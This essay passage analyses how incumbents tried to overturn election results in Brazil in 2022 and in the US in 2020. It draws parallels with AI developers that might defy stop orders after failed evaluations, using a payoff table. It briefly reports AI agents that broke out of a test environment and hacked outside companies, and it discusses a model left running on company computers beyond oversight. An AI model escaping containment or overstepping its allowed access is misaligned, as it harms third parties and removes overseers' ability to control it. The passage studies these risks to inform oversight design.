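President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil lost the runoff of 30 October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 49.1 per cent to 50.9, a much narrower defeat than Gbagbo's. Bolsonaro never clearly conceded. Two days later he spoke briefly without acknowledging defeat, and his chief of staff then said the transition could begin. Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

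Brazil had one official count, which the national electoral court published on the night of the vote, and no rival body contradicted it. Bolsonaro's allies also had good reason to accept it, because his party had just won more seats than any other in the lower house, in a first round that used the same voting machines. When the party asked the court to throw out runoff votes from older machines, the court's president told it to include the first round in its complaint. When the party did not, he rejected the request and fined it.

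So accepting defeat was worth much more to the party than to its leader. Bolsonaro had said in 2021 that his future held only prison, death or victory, which implies a very low payoff from losing (L). But he needed help to stay in office, and the commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to support his plans. A payoff calculation for the leader alone would have left out the decisions of the people whose help he needed.

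In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. The sentence came too late to affect his choice in 2022, but it should raise the C that a future Brazilian president expects. American penalties after 2020 were much less consistent.

### The same calculation for an AI developer

A developer that fails an independent evaluation can make the same calculation. L is now what the company keeps if it withdraws the model or stops the training run, W is what it gains by carrying on, and C is the penalty if it carries on and someone stops it. The numbers are again illustrative.

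| Situation | L | W | C | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Rivals race ahead if it stops | 10 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |
| It has a decisive lead | 40 | 200 | 50 | 0.36 |
| The penalty is negligible | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| All three | 10 | 200 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the last row, a company with a one-in-ten chance of getting away with refusal would do better to refuse.

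Competition lowers L because a company that stops alone may lose its place to rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people who work at these companies signed a petition for an international system to slow AI development, and acknowledged that no single company could ease off because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if they all stopped, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

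This pressure is real, but it is also a convenient excuse, and it doesn't rule out every pause. Axios reported in the same article that OpenAI stopped its own model training after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked two outside companies. A company loses little from a short pause if it expects to catch up. It would lose much more if a few months' lead allowed a rival to build its own successor models and stay ahead permanently, because the chance to "play again" would then be worth very little.

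A lead raises W, and sometimes the adverse finding also shows how valuable the model is. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that went unnoticed for nearly two decades. An evaluator could treat that ability as grounds for a stop order, while the company or a government might see it as a reason to keep the model running.

Przeworski saw a vote as a warning, because a losing president learns from it roughly how many people are on the other side. A failed evaluation also lacks this warning, since the developer learns that its model fell short of a standard but not who would act if it ignored the finding.

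Fearon's doubt about virtuous leaders applies here. Executives who sincerely worry about AI may believe that their company is more careful than its rivals, and conclude that stopping would let a less careful company take the lead. They could then refuse to stop because they think continuing is safer.

An order or agreement that stopped all the leading developers at once would remove much of what a developer loses by stopping. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026. It would have to cover Chinese developers too, or American companies would still fear falling behind. Even then, raising L from 10 back to 40 in the table's last row would lift the break-even point only from 0.05 to 0.2. Bringing it back to 0.6 would also require a penalty of 200, as much as the developer stood to gain by carrying on.

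## Certification boards and courts in the 2020 dispute

A defeated president who wants to stay in office needs someone to change the result or set it aside. In November 2020 Trump and his supporters turned to the boards that certify vote totals, hoping a few members could delay a whole state's result. They also filed dozens of lawsuits. Both attempts failed, though a board in Detroit's county refused to certify for a few hours one evening.

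### Why a board has to certify

Other officials check the totals in a canvass before a board certifies them. *Election Certification Is Not Optional* (Rodriguez, Menendez and colleagues, 2024) compares the canvass to a financial audit. Election staff check the number of ballots against the number of voters who signed in, trace where the ballots came from and refer anything suspicious to law enforcement. A board member who then certifies the totals attests only that they match the returns from the precincts.

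A board member who suspects fraud can better pursue the suspicion through a recount or a court. A recount goes back to the ballots, and a court can hear witnesses under oath and let the other side question them. A certification meeting is poorly suited to either task because it has to finish within days and its members may belong to the parties that competed in the election. In Michigan, each of the two main parties holds two of the four seats on every board. If those members could weigh claims of fraud, the losing party could block any result it disliked. Rodriguez and colleagues trace the modern rule to that kind of abuse. Legislators and judges removed officials' discretion after partisan officials had sabotaged certification to change who won.

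In 1892, Michigan's supreme court ordered local officials to canvass the returns because their duties were "purely ministerial and clerical", according to Protect Democracy's *Michigan Election Certification Processes and Guardrails*. The court described the state board's duty in the same way in 1942.

The court in the 1892 case issued a writ of mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a duty. Mandamus works well for a ministerial duty because there is only one way to perform it. A judge can order a board to certify the totals by Friday, and anyone can then see whether it has. It would be much harder to order an official to use good judgment and check for compliance. A Michigan official who defies a writ of mandamus risks fines for contempt of court, and the governor can remove officials who violate a clear legal duty.

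Michigan also has a remedy that needs no lawsuit. If a county board fails to certify in time, the state board takes over the county's records and certifies the results itself. Under current law, the county pays for this.

Some Republicans think the rule leaves local officials with too little to do. Kory Langhofer, a lawyer who sued to overturn an Arizona instruction that counties must certify, argued that elected supervisors need some discretion because "the system is stronger when you have multiple eyes on it". *Early controversies over election certification in battleground states raise concerns* (Riccardi and Cappelletti, 2024) also quotes Jonathan Diaz of the Campaign Legal Center, who replied that officials can't reject a result "because of their vibes". Langhofer is right that more eyes help, but they help most during the canvass, when staff can still correct a mistake, and a veto at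 the end would give officials a lot of power while adding little scrutiny.

The duty to certify applies only once the count is finished, and in 2020 the canvass was complete. In 2013, by contrast, Wayne County's board declined to certify Detroit's mayoral primary because officials had not finished tabulating the write-in votes, a board member told CBS News.

### The tie in Wayne County

Wayne County, which contains Detroit, is Michigan's largest county and a Democratic stronghold. Its board met on 17 November 2020, the last day for counties to finish their canvasses. The two Republican members, Monica Palmer and William Hartmann, voted against certifying, and the two Democrats voted in favor. The tie left the votes of more than 800,000 people uncertified.

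The Republicans objected to unbalanced precincts, where the number of voters in the poll book does not match the number of ballots. In Detroit, 33 per cent of election-day precincts and 70 per cent of absentee ones were unbalanced, according to Michigan Public's *Wayne County Board of Canvassers deadlocks, then reverses and votes to certify* (2020). Palmer said she did not believe the poll books were complete and accurate.

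The mismatches behind those percentages were small, with most of the counts off by fewer than four votes, Bridge Michigan (2020) reported. A mismatch can occur when a voter signs in but tires of the line and goes home, or when a paper jam causes a machine to read a ballot twice. At four votes each, more than 38,000 precincts would all have to be wrong in Biden's favor to account for his lead in Michigan.

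Palmer did have one reasonable point. Michigan forbids a recount in a precinct whose books don't balance, so careless record-keeping removes a later check on the result. But the board had unanimously certified the 2016 general election and the August 2020 primary despite the same problem. Several other large Michigan counties also had unbalanced precincts in November, and their boards certified unanimously. When asked, Palmer could not name a statute that allowed her to refuse.

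After the tie, she proposed certifying the whole county except Detroit, although she had noted that the suburb of Livonia also had unbalanced precincts. Biden had won Detroit by 232,908 votes to 12,654. Without the city's votes, Trump would have led in Michigan by about 66,000.

The proposal failed and made people angrier. For more than two hours, members of the public told the two Republicans over Zoom that they were disenfranchising a mostly Black city. Trump meanwhile praised the refusal on Twitter. Jenna Ellis, one of his legal advisers, wrote that if the state board also refused, Michigan's Republican legislature would choose the electors.

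Palmer and Hartmann reversed their position the same evening, while the meeting's sound was accidentally off. Jonathan Kinloch, one of the Democrats, told CBS News that he and Palmer had worked out a deal in which all four members would vote to certify and the board would ask Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, for a comprehensive audit of the unbalanced precincts.

Trump then called the two Republicans. Rodriguez and colleagues write that he pressed them not to sign and indicated that the Republican National Committee would provide lawyers. The next day both said they had voted to certify only after "hours of sustained pressure" and wanted to take their votes back, according to Michigan Public's *GOP members of Wayne County Board of Canvassers want to rescind votes* (2020). They filed affidavits, but Michigan law gave them no way to rescind a completed certification.

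A lasting tie would probably have achieved much less than Ellis hoped. The state would have finished the county's canvass, and experts from both parties told Bridge Michigan that Biden would still have won. So the public anger may have prevented some days of confusion rather than a different election result. It was also luck that the anger favored certification, since a crowd in a county that had voted heavily for Trump might have pressed its board not to certify.

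Trump's own authority was of little use to him here because he could not fire a county canvasser. On the day of the tie he did fire Christopher Krebs, the federal official in charge of election cybersecurity, who had publicly contradicted his claims of fraud. Boehm (2020), in *Trump's Attempts To Undo the Election Won't Work*, quotes Walter Olson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying the country was lucky that Washington did not run its elections.

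### Aaron Van Langevelde's vote

Michigan's state board met six days later, on 23 November. It also had two Democrats and two Republicans, and one of the Republicans, Norman Shinkle, had refused to say how he would vote. Allies of Trump and of the losing Republican Senate candidate wanted the board to wait two weeks to allow an audit of Wayne County, the Associated Press reported.

The other Republican, Aaron Van Langevelde, said the board had no power to delay certification. In his view the law plainly required its members to certify whatever result the returns showed. Michigan Public's *Michigan certifies Nov. 3 election results in 3-0 vote* (2020) reports that he voted with the two Democrats to certify, while Shinkle abstained. Shinkle cited serious problems in Detroit and told the meeting that "Michigan has a problem conducting elections", according to The Washington Times (2020).

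States United's *Michigan Memo* (2020), written for the meeting, set out the same reading of the law as Van Langevelde's. The state board adds up the returns that the counties send and does not investigate them. If the counties had sent bad figures, a court or a recount would have had to correct them. Van Langevelde therefore did not have to decide whether Detroit's election had gone well or believe that Biden deserved to win.

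This narrow reading probably made his vote easier to defend to other Republicans, but the state party did not nominate him for another term when his ended in January 2021. ClickOnDetroit's *Aaron Van Langevelde* notes that his replacement, Tony Daunt, had applauded the certification and said that the vote should have been 4–0. If the party wanted a more obedient board, it is hard to explain why it nominated someone who agreed with Van Langevelde's vote to certify Biden's win.

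Still, it is uncomfortable that one man's vote mattered so much. If he had refused, Michigan's supreme court could have ordered the board to certify, and the 1942 case suggests it would have. But getting that order would have taken time, and the safe-harbor deadline was only 15 days away.

### Georgia's ballots, counted three times

Certification does not help persuade someone who thinks the machines misreported the votes. Georgia could test that claim because its voters had cast paper ballots. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican secretary of state whom Trump later phoned to ask for more votes, had the counties count every presidential vote again by hand.

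A hand count does not rely on the software that produced the first totals. If someone had altered the software to switch votes, the hand count would have differed from the machine count by a wide margin, and it did not. Workers did find ballots that a few counties had left out of the first count, so the hand count caught real mistakes. Those ballots reduced Biden's lead somewhat, but he was still ahead, and Georgia certified his win.

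The margin was small enough for Trump's campaign to demand a recount. The counties scanned all the ballots again, and Biden won that count too.

A recount cannot settle every complaint. If officials accept an absentee ballot from an ineligible voter and then separate it from its envelope, every later count will include it. Investigators have to check voter records and signatures to find such ballots. Claims about ineligible voters, forged signatures and broken rules therefore went to court.

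### The lawsuits in numbers

*2020 Election Litigation* (Levi, Thorn and Macy, 2021) counts more than 60 cases in 12 states. The judges included Democrats and Republicans, and presidents from Carter to Trump had appointed the federal judges. Danforth and colleagues examined each count in 64 cases. Trump's side withdrew 14 cases and judges dismissed another 20 before a hearing on the merits, meaning a hearing on whether the claims were right in fact and law. The remaining 30 had such a hearing, including the only case that Trump's side won, a minor one.

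The win was in Pennsylvania and concerned a three-day extension of the deadline for absentee voters to show identification, according to WITF's *These Republicans did a deep dive into 2020 election lawsuits* (2022).

The figure of 20 covers every kind of early dismissal. The two most familiar grounds were lateness and a lack of standing, meaning the plaintiff had not shown a personal injury that a court could remedy. The cases are hard to divide between the two because judges often gave several reasons at once. In *Boland v. Raffensperger*, a Georgia voter relied partly on a YouTube video that supposedly proved more than 20,000 people had voted illegally. The judge found that the voter had sued the wrong defendants, had challenged a year-old procedure too late and lacked standing. She added that even if she accepted some of his allegations, they did not show enough illegal votes to change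 the result.

A federal appeals court did something similar with a suit Trump filed in Wisconsin two days after the state certified its results. It held that his delay was enough to defeat the claim, then said the claim would "fare no better" on the merits.

### Pennsylvania: "not a fraud case"

The most quoted opinion of the dispute is probably *Donald J. Trump for President v. Secretary Commonwealth of PA* (2020), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. Judge Stephanos Bibas, a Trump appointee, wrote it for a unanimous three-judge panel on 27 November.

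Trump's campaign made two main complaints. It said that some counties had told voters about technical defects in their mail ballots and let them fix them, while others had not. It also said that officials had kept its observers too far from the counting, between six and 25 feet away in Philadelphia. His lawyer, Rudolph Giuliani, told the trial judge that "this is not a fraud case," although Trump was alleging massive fraud in public.

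The narrow question on appeal was whether the trial judge had been right to refuse to let the campaign amend its complaint a second time. Bibas held that the refusal was correct, because the campaign had asked only days before the deadline for counties to certify. The campaign had told the court that no meaningful remedy would be possible after that date.

Bibas also held that another amendment to the complaint would have been pointless. "Charges require specific allegations and then proof," he wrote, and he found neither. The campaign had not alleged that any county treated its observers or voters worse than Biden's. It claimed "upon information and belief" that a large share of 1.5 million mail ballots should not have counted, which Bibas said meant that the campaign suspected this or had heard it.

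The disputed ballots were also too few to change the result. Four of the seven counties in the case, including the three most populous, said they had notified only about 6,500 voters of defects. Bibas reasoned that even if 10,000 voters had fixed their ballots and all of them had chosen Biden, those votes would make up less than an eighth of Biden's certified margin. The campaign still wanted the court to block the certified result, and its proposed complaint asked for the state legislature to choose the electors. Bibas called throwing out millions of votes unprecedented.

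### Wisconsin: four votes to three

Trump came closest to succeeding in *Trump v. Biden* (2020), before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. His campaign had requested recounts in only two of the state's 72 counties, Milwaukee and Dane. The recounts raised Biden's lead by 255 votes. The campaign then asked the courts to throw out four groups of ballots from those counties, totaling more than 220,000.

| Ballots the campaign wanted to exclude | Number | Majority's ruling |
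|---|---|---|
| From voters who had declared themselves "indefinitely confined" | More than 28,000 | Without merit |
| Cast in person before election day | 170,140 | Too late |
| In envelopes where a clerk had added part of a witness's address | Several thousand | Too late |
| Collected at two events in Madison's parks | 17,271 | Too late |

Wisconsin lets people who cannot leave home because of age, illness or disability receive absentee ballots without showing photo identification. In March 2020 clerks in both counties wrongly suggested on Facebook that the pandemic allowed everyone to claim this status, and the court corrected them within a week. The campaign wanted to exclude the ballots of every voter in the two counties who had claimed the status since the Facebook posts, including those who really were housebound. The majority said this had no basis "in reason or law".

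The court rejected the other challenges under laches, a doctrine that bars a claim if the plaintiff waited unreasonably long and the delay harmed others. The campaign argued that the form early voters had signed was not a proper application for a ballot. Wisconsin had used that form since 2010, and 651,422 voters statewide had used it in this election. The state's guidance on witness addresses dated from 2016, when Trump won Wisconsin. A lawyer for the state legislature had publicly warned Madison that its planned park events might be illegal, but the campaign had not sued.

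Brian Hagedorn, a conservative who joined the court's three liberals, wrote the opinion. He compared the campaign to a team "challenging the rulebook adopted before the season began". If courts allowed such late challenges, a candidate could notice a doubtful practice, keep quiet, and complain only after losing. Voters who had followed official instructions would then lose their votes over a dispute they had never heard of.

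The three dissenters thought the majority was avoiding its job. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack argued that the law allows a clerk to return a defective envelope to the voter but not to fill in the missing address. She wrote that the majority had thrown "the cloak of laches over numerous problems" that would come back at later elections. Annette Ziegler called the ruling a game of "gotcha" because no one had told candidates that a deadline existed (quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Strikes Down Trump Case*).

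The vote makes the case look closer than it was. In her dissent, which the other two dissenters also joined, Roggensack repeated her earlier statement that bad official advice did not necessarily mean the court should discard the ballots of people who had followed it. She said the remedy Trump wanted "may be out of reach". So the dissenters wanted the court to decide what the law was, but they had not committed to overturning the result.

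There was very little time left to resolve the dispute. The campaign first asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to take the case directly, but on 3 December the court sent it to a lower court instead (*Trump v. Evers*, 2020). The final ruling came on 14 December, less than an hour before Wisconsin's electors voted (Kenneally and Schultz, 2020, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Rejects Trump's Election Challenge*).

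### Texas tries to sue four other states

In the last large case, Texas asked the US Supreme Court for permission to sue Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin over how they had run their elections. Those states had 62 electoral votes, and without them Biden would not have had a majority. Trump asked to join the case, and 17 Republican state attorneys general supported it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Supreme Court Ruling Probably Dooms Trump Attempt to Block Biden Election*.

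In an order of a few sentences on 11 December 2020, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear *Texas v. Pennsylvania*. It said Texas had shown no interest that a court could recognize "in the manner in which another State conducts its elections." Texas voters had chosen their own electors without interference.

Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas would have let Texas file its complaint because they thought the Court had to accept any lawsuit between states, but they added that they "would not grant other relief". No justice was willing to give Texas the temporary orders it wanted against the four states.

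Trump complained that the Court's exclusive focus on standing made it very difficult to present a case on the merits. The legal blog 600 Camp's *Standing, etc* (2020) called this accurate. Berry (2020), in *The Supreme Court Was Right*, replied that standing is not a technicality, because it keeps judges within their limited constitutional role. A practical argument for requiring standing seems stronger than this constitutional one. If Texas could sue over Pennsylvania's ballots, California could sue over Florida's, and any close election could end with states suing each other in the Supreme Court.

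### Who had to prove what

In all these disputes, the certified result stood unless a challenger proved that it should not. Trump's side had to show that someone had broken the rules and, if it wanted a different winner, that the violation affected enough votes to change the result. Biden did not have to show that officials in Philadelphia or Detroit had made no mistakes.

Challengers can meet that burden. Bibas discussed *Marks v. Stinson*, a 1994 case about a Pennsylvania election won by 461 votes. The trial judge found that the winning campaign had forged ballots and lied to voters, and it had gained about 600 absentee applications. Even then, the appeals court said the judge should not order officials to certify the other candidate unless the evidence showed that candidate would have won without the wrongdoing.

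In Arizona, a judge let Trump's side look for such evidence. Kelli Ward, who had hoped to be one of Trump's electors, claimed officials had been careless in checking signatures and copying damaged ballots. The judge let experts for both sides examine 100 randomly chosen signatures. Ward's expert could not confirm six and the other side's could not confirm 11, but neither found a sign of forgery. The parties also examined 1,626 ballots that officials had copied by hand so that machines could read them, and found errors in the presidential vote on nine. Levi and colleagues report that correcting these errors would have given Trump seven more votes and Biden two.

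A sample of 100 signatures could easily have missed a problem that affected one ballot in 200, but it was very unlikely to miss fraud on the scale that Trump alleged. Ward had the burden of proof, so the remaining uncertainty did not help her.

A Nevada judge was similarly lenient about evidence. Trump's would-be electors submitted written statements from witnesses whom nobody had cross-examined. They also presented experts, some of whom could not say where their data came from. The judge called the statements inadmissible, considered them anyway, and concluded that the fraud claims failed "under any standard of evidence".

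The burden of proof sometimes fell on the parties defending the result. To use the defense of laches, which bars claims brought too late, Biden and the election officials in Wisconsin had to prove that the Trump campaign had delayed unreasonably and that the delay caused harm. They did so easily because the dates were on record.

An AI developer that disputes an adverse finding could be in a much better position than Trump was. If a regulator must prove in court that a model is dangerous before it can stop the company, the company can keep running the model while the evidence is unclear. It would lose that advantage if it had to prove that the model is safe. Although Trump was the incumbent, the burden of proof was on him once the states had certified the results. His lawyers had about five weeks to produce strong evidence and could not do so.

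### Did the courts hear the claims?

Many of Trump's supporters believe that judges threw out his cases on technicalities and never looked at the evidence. They have a point about some cases. The conservative MacIver Institute complained in *Questions Over Election Law Go Unanswered in SCOWI Decision* (2020) that Wisconsin's court had left the disputed rules unsettled, which was largely true of the rule on witness addresses. Hagedorn wrote in a separate opinion, which one other justice joined, that the early-voting form was valid and the park events were legal. On the addresses, he said only that the campaign had not shown which ballots were defective, and he suggested that officials and legislators revisit the question.

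Lin Wood, a Georgia voter, sued to stop the state from certifying the election and lost in the trial court. The appeals court held that he had no standing, because he shared any harm to his vote with everyone else, and that it was too late to stop the certification, because Georgia had already certified. A person who is told that he has no right to complain and that the matter is over will not feel that anyone has listened to him.

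But the general claim is wrong. Nearly half of the cases that Danforth and colleagues examined had a hearing on the merits, and Trump's side withdrew some of the others. Danforth's group concluded that the cases failed for lack of evidence, not because judges were unfair. Co-author David Hoppe told WITF that the claims of theft grew stronger as "the evidence got weaker and weaker". A separate review, the Campaign Legal Center's *Results of Lawsuits Regarding the 2020 Elections*, also found that judges had decided many cases on the merits.

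In February 2021, the Epoch Times, a newspaper sympathetic to Trump, gave a very different figure, claiming that he had won two-thirds of the cases in which courts considered the merits. PolitiFact's *Trump did not win two-thirds of election lawsuits* traced this figure to a database that went back to March 2020 and included suits that were not about the presidential result and suits in which Trump's campaign was not the plaintiff. The newspaper changed its headline after PolitiFact contacted it.

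The unheard claims were also less dramatic than that phrase suggests. In Wisconsin they concerned the form used to apply for absentee ballots, incomplete witness addresses, and ballots collected at two events in city parks. In Pennsylvania the campaign's own lawyer had said it was not alleging fraud. A dismissed case may have concealed a serious problem, but nobody has since produced one that would have changed a state's result.

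### No court had to order a president to leave

Almost everything Trump's side asked for required a court to act, whether by stopping a certification, discarding ballots or letting a legislature choose the electors. When judges refused, the certified totals stood and the process moved on to the next date. Nobody had to enforce those refusals, and Trump had no useful way to disobey them.

No judge ordered Trump out of the White House, and none needed to, because his term ended on 20 January 2021. The 2020 dispute therefore does not show whether he would have obeyed such an order, or who would have enforced it if he had refused. Courts have no troops and depend on other officials to enforce their decisions.

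A court that rejected an AI developer's lawsuit against a binding stop order would also leave things as they were, but the model might still be running on the company's own computers. Someone would then have to make the company switch it off, which is harder than any task the judges faced in 2020.

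## The officials whose cooperation the incumbent needed

Once the states had certified Biden's win, Trump could stay in office only if other people acted. A state official could announce new totals, a legislature could name different electors, the Justice Department could cast doubt on the result, or the vice president could set votes aside. Trump could do none of these things himself, and nearly everyone he asked to do them was a Republican who had supported him.

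The January 6 Select Committee's *Executive Summary* and Jack Smith's *Final Report of the Special Counsel Under 28 C.F.R. § 600.8* (2025) describe these requests in detail. The House committee, which investigated the attack on the Capitol, had seven Democrats and two Republican critics of Trump, so no member defended him. But its most important witnesses were Trump appointees and other Republicans. Smith, a special counsel at the Justice Department, charged Trump with four felonies in 2023 and dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election, so no trial jury evaluated Smith's evidence.

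Earlier, Emily Murphy, whom Trump had appointed to run the General Services Administration, had helped him by waiting. She had to "ascertain" the apparent winner before Biden's staff could get government money, offices and access to departments. News organizations called the election on 7 November, but Murphy did not sign until 23 November, the day Michigan certified. She wrote that nobody in the administration had pressured her. The law set no deadline and no test for deciding who had won, so her caution was hard to challenge. The delay did not affect who would take office, but it left Biden's team without this support for 16 of the 74 days between the call and the inauguration.

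### Georgia, Michigan and Arizona

On 2 January 2021 Trump called Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, and asked him to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin. Raffensperger and his lawyer, Ryan Germany, answered Trump's fraud claims. Trump said that close to 5,000 dead people had voted, and Raffensperger said the number was two. When Trump said workers had scanned the same ballots three times, Raffensperger offered to send him a link to the video, and Trump replied, "I don't care about a link." Germany explained that the supposed out-of-state voters had moved back to Georgia years earlier. Trump also warned the two men that failing to report the alleged fraud was a criminal offense and "a big risk" to them.

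A recording reached the press the next day, so the words are not in dispute. Trump has described the call as perfect. A generous reading is that he believed Georgia had counted far more than 11,780 illegal votes and wanted officials to look for them. This is hard to accept because he gave an exact figure, and people who want an investigation do not usually specify the result. Smith also found that Trump never contacted election officials in any other state to check whether his claims were true.

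Raffensperger could not have kept Trump in office on his own. Georgia's electors had already voted, so a new total would have needed a legal basis, a new certificate from the governor and acceptance by Congress. Trump would also have needed to reverse the results in other states.

Trump had started with state legislators. The Constitution lets each legislature decide how its state appoints electors, and his allies argued that a Republican legislature could therefore take the choice back from the voters. John Eastman, a law professor who later advised Trump, had rejected this idea in writing before the election because he did not think a legislature could change the rules once people had voted.

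On 20 November Trump brought Mike Shirkey and Lee Chatfield, the Republican leaders of Michigan's two legislative chambers, to the White House. Giuliani joined by telephone. Trump told them to "have some backbone and do the right thing", which Chatfield understood to mean naming Trump's electors. Shirkey said he would not do anything that broke Michigan law. Smith writes that Shirkey also told Trump he had lost because he did badly in two usually Republican counties and among educated women, and that this displeased Trump. Afterwards Shirkey and Chatfield announced that they had seen nothing that would change the outcome and would follow the normal process.

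Two days later Trump and Giuliani called Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of Arizona's House of Representatives. They wanted him to call the legislature into session and replace Biden's electors. Bowers asked for evidence and never received it. He recalled that Giuliani admitted at a later meeting, "we've got lots of theories, we just don't have the evidence." Bowers said that doing what they wanted would break his oath.

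Shirkey and Bowers were harassed for refusing. Trump or his team tweeted Shirkey's cellphone number, and Shirkey received nearly 4,000 text messages. Demonstrators, one of them armed, came to Bowers's home, and someone drove a truck through his neighborhood with a sign calling him a pedophile. Still, the January 6 Select Committee found no evidence that a majority in any state legislature would even have tried to change the state's electors.

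### The alternate electors

Trump had more success with people who held no office. On 14 December, while Biden's electors were voting, Republicans in seven states that Biden had won met and signed certificates for Trump. The states were Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together had 84 electoral votes.

Kenneth Chesebro, a lawyer working with the campaign, first presented the second set of electoral votes as a precaution. If a court later awarded a state to Trump, his electors would need to have voted on the required day. Democrats in Hawaii had done the same in 1960, but a recount was still under way there, and it eventually put Kennedy ahead. By mid-December 2020, Trump's side had lost nearly all its cases, and Chesebro was describing how the vice president could use the second set of certificates without any court ruling.

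Many of the signers seem not to have known this. One told investigators that he would not have signed if he had known the plan was to pressure Pence. The chairman of Wisconsin's Republican Party said organizers had told him the votes would count only if a court ruled for Trump. Pennsylvania's and New Mexico's certificates stated a similar condition, but the other five described the signers as duly elected. Some of Trump's original nominees refused to take part, and organizers had to replace them. One Pennsylvanian who refused called the plan illegal and an attempt "to overthrow the Government".

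Others understood the plan. Smith quotes a campaign agent who wrote on 8 December about sending "fake" votes to Pence, then suggested "alternative" as a better word. The Republican National Committee helped organize the electors. Two of the campaign's lawyers had doubts, and one, Justin Clark, told his colleagues he would no longer take part.

So it was fairly easy to find people who would sign, but the certificates were useless unless someone with authority treated them as real. Pence's counsel, Greg Jacob, advised him on 2 January that none of them qualified, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. When two Republican members' offices tried to deliver Wisconsin's copy by hand on 6 January, an aide to Pence refused to take it.

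### The Justice Department on 3 January

Attorney General William Barr said publicly on 1 December that the Justice Department had not found enough fraud to change the outcome. He later told the House committee that the department's decision to investigate had mattered a great deal. If it had refused to investigate until Biden took office, he said, "I'm not sure we would've had a transition at all."

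Barr left later that month, and Jeffrey Rosen became acting attorney general, with Richard Donoghue as his deputy. Trump spoke to Rosen almost every day from 23 December to 3 January. On 27 December Donoghue spent about 90 minutes on the phone with Trump, rebutting fraud claims. According to Donoghue's notes, Trump told him to "just say the election was corrupt" and leave the rest to Trump and Republicans in Congress.

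Jeffrey Clark, who ran the department's civil division, was willing to cooperate. On 28 December he sent Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to Georgia's leaders. It falsely claimed that the department had "identified significant concerns" about the election, and it recommended that the legislature meet to reconsider its electors. Donoghue replied within about an hour that there was no chance he would sign. Trump then offered Clark Rosen's job. Clark told Rosen that he would turn down the offer if Rosen signed the letter. Rosen refused, and Clark accepted the job.

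Rosen asked for a meeting with Trump. Beforehand, one of Rosen's aides called the assistant attorneys general, who run the department's divisions, and they agreed almost at once to resign if Clark took over. In the Oval Office that evening, Trump asked one of them, Steven Engel, whether he would really leave. Engel said he would, and that Clark would be leading a "graveyard". Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, called the letter a "murder-suicide pact" and also threatened to resign. Donoghue reminded Trump that he had chosen these people.

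Trump dropped his plan to make Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general after the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign. "The bureaucracy will eat you alive," he told Clark. Trump had the power to appoint him, but Clark could not have rebuilt the department's leadership in the 17 days left in Trump's term. A threat to resign works only if the employer needs the people making it, and a company may need them less if its AI systems can do their jobs.

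According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), Clark denied having a plan to remove Rosen, said he had taken part in a "candid discussion of options and pros and cons with the president", and accused others of distorting what happened. His draft letter and Donoghue's written refusal both survive, however.

Democratic and Republican senators drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Axios' *Senate panel releases most detailed report yet on Trump's DOJ pressure campaign* (2021) describes the Democrats' report, which runs to 394 pages and draws on interviews with three former senior officials. Dick Durbin, who led the inquiry, said the country had been "only a half-step away from a full-blown constitutional crisis" (Senate Judiciary Committee). The Republicans replied the same day that Trump had followed his senior advisers' recommendations (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases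 Republican Report on Review of Trump’s management of Justice Department*). Trump did follow them at the end of the meeting, but Smith concluded that Trump dropped Clark only because of the threatened resignations, and Trump's parting words to Clark support that conclusion.

Trump did get his way on a smaller matter, the removal of BJay Pak, the chief federal prosecutor in Atlanta. He considered Pak a "never-Trumper" and wanted to fire him, and Pak resigned under pressure (Talking Points Memo's *Senate Report On Trump’s Attempts To Weaponize DOJ To Overturn 2020 Election*).

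### Pence and the Eastman theory

Because the states and the Justice Department were unwilling to help, Trump's last hope was the count in Congress. Eastman proposed that Pence, as presiding officer, skip the certificates from any state that had sent a second set and save them until the end. *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals* (Jacob, 2021) set out these steps for Pence on the eve of the count.

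At a meeting in the Oval Office on 4 January, Eastman said Pence could either reject the seven states' votes or send them back to the legislatures to choose again. If Pence rejected the votes, Trump would have 232 electors and Biden 222. Since Trump would still be short of 270, the choice would probably pass to the House of Representatives, where Republicans controlled most of the state delegations. Smith calls the lawyer at this meeting "Co-Conspirator 2", and Just Security, a law and policy site, identifies him as Eastman.

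The Electoral Count Act of 1887 was an obstacle for the incumbent because its tiebreaker favored the votes a governor had certified. Eastman argued that this was unconstitutional in a memo that the voting-law site Democracy Docket posted as *Jan 3 memo on Jan 6 scenario* (2023). He wrote that the Twelfth Amendment provides for a joint session, while the Act has the chambers decide separately. He also argued that the Act puts the governor above the legislature, which the Constitution charges with deciding how to appoint electors.

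This part of the argument was respectable, since scholars had questioned the Act's constitutionality for years. But even if the Act were void, the Twelfth Amendment requires only that the vice president open the certificates and that "the votes shall then be counted." It does not give the vice president the power to decide which votes are valid. Eastman himself had written in October 2020 that nothing in the law suggested that the presiding officer decides alone.

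Eastman continued to concede points in private. He told Jacob that the Supreme Court would unanimously reject the theory, and that he would not want Kamala Harris to have the same power in 2025. He also admitted to Pence, in front of Trump, that both proposals would violate the Act. Trump said he preferred the first proposal.

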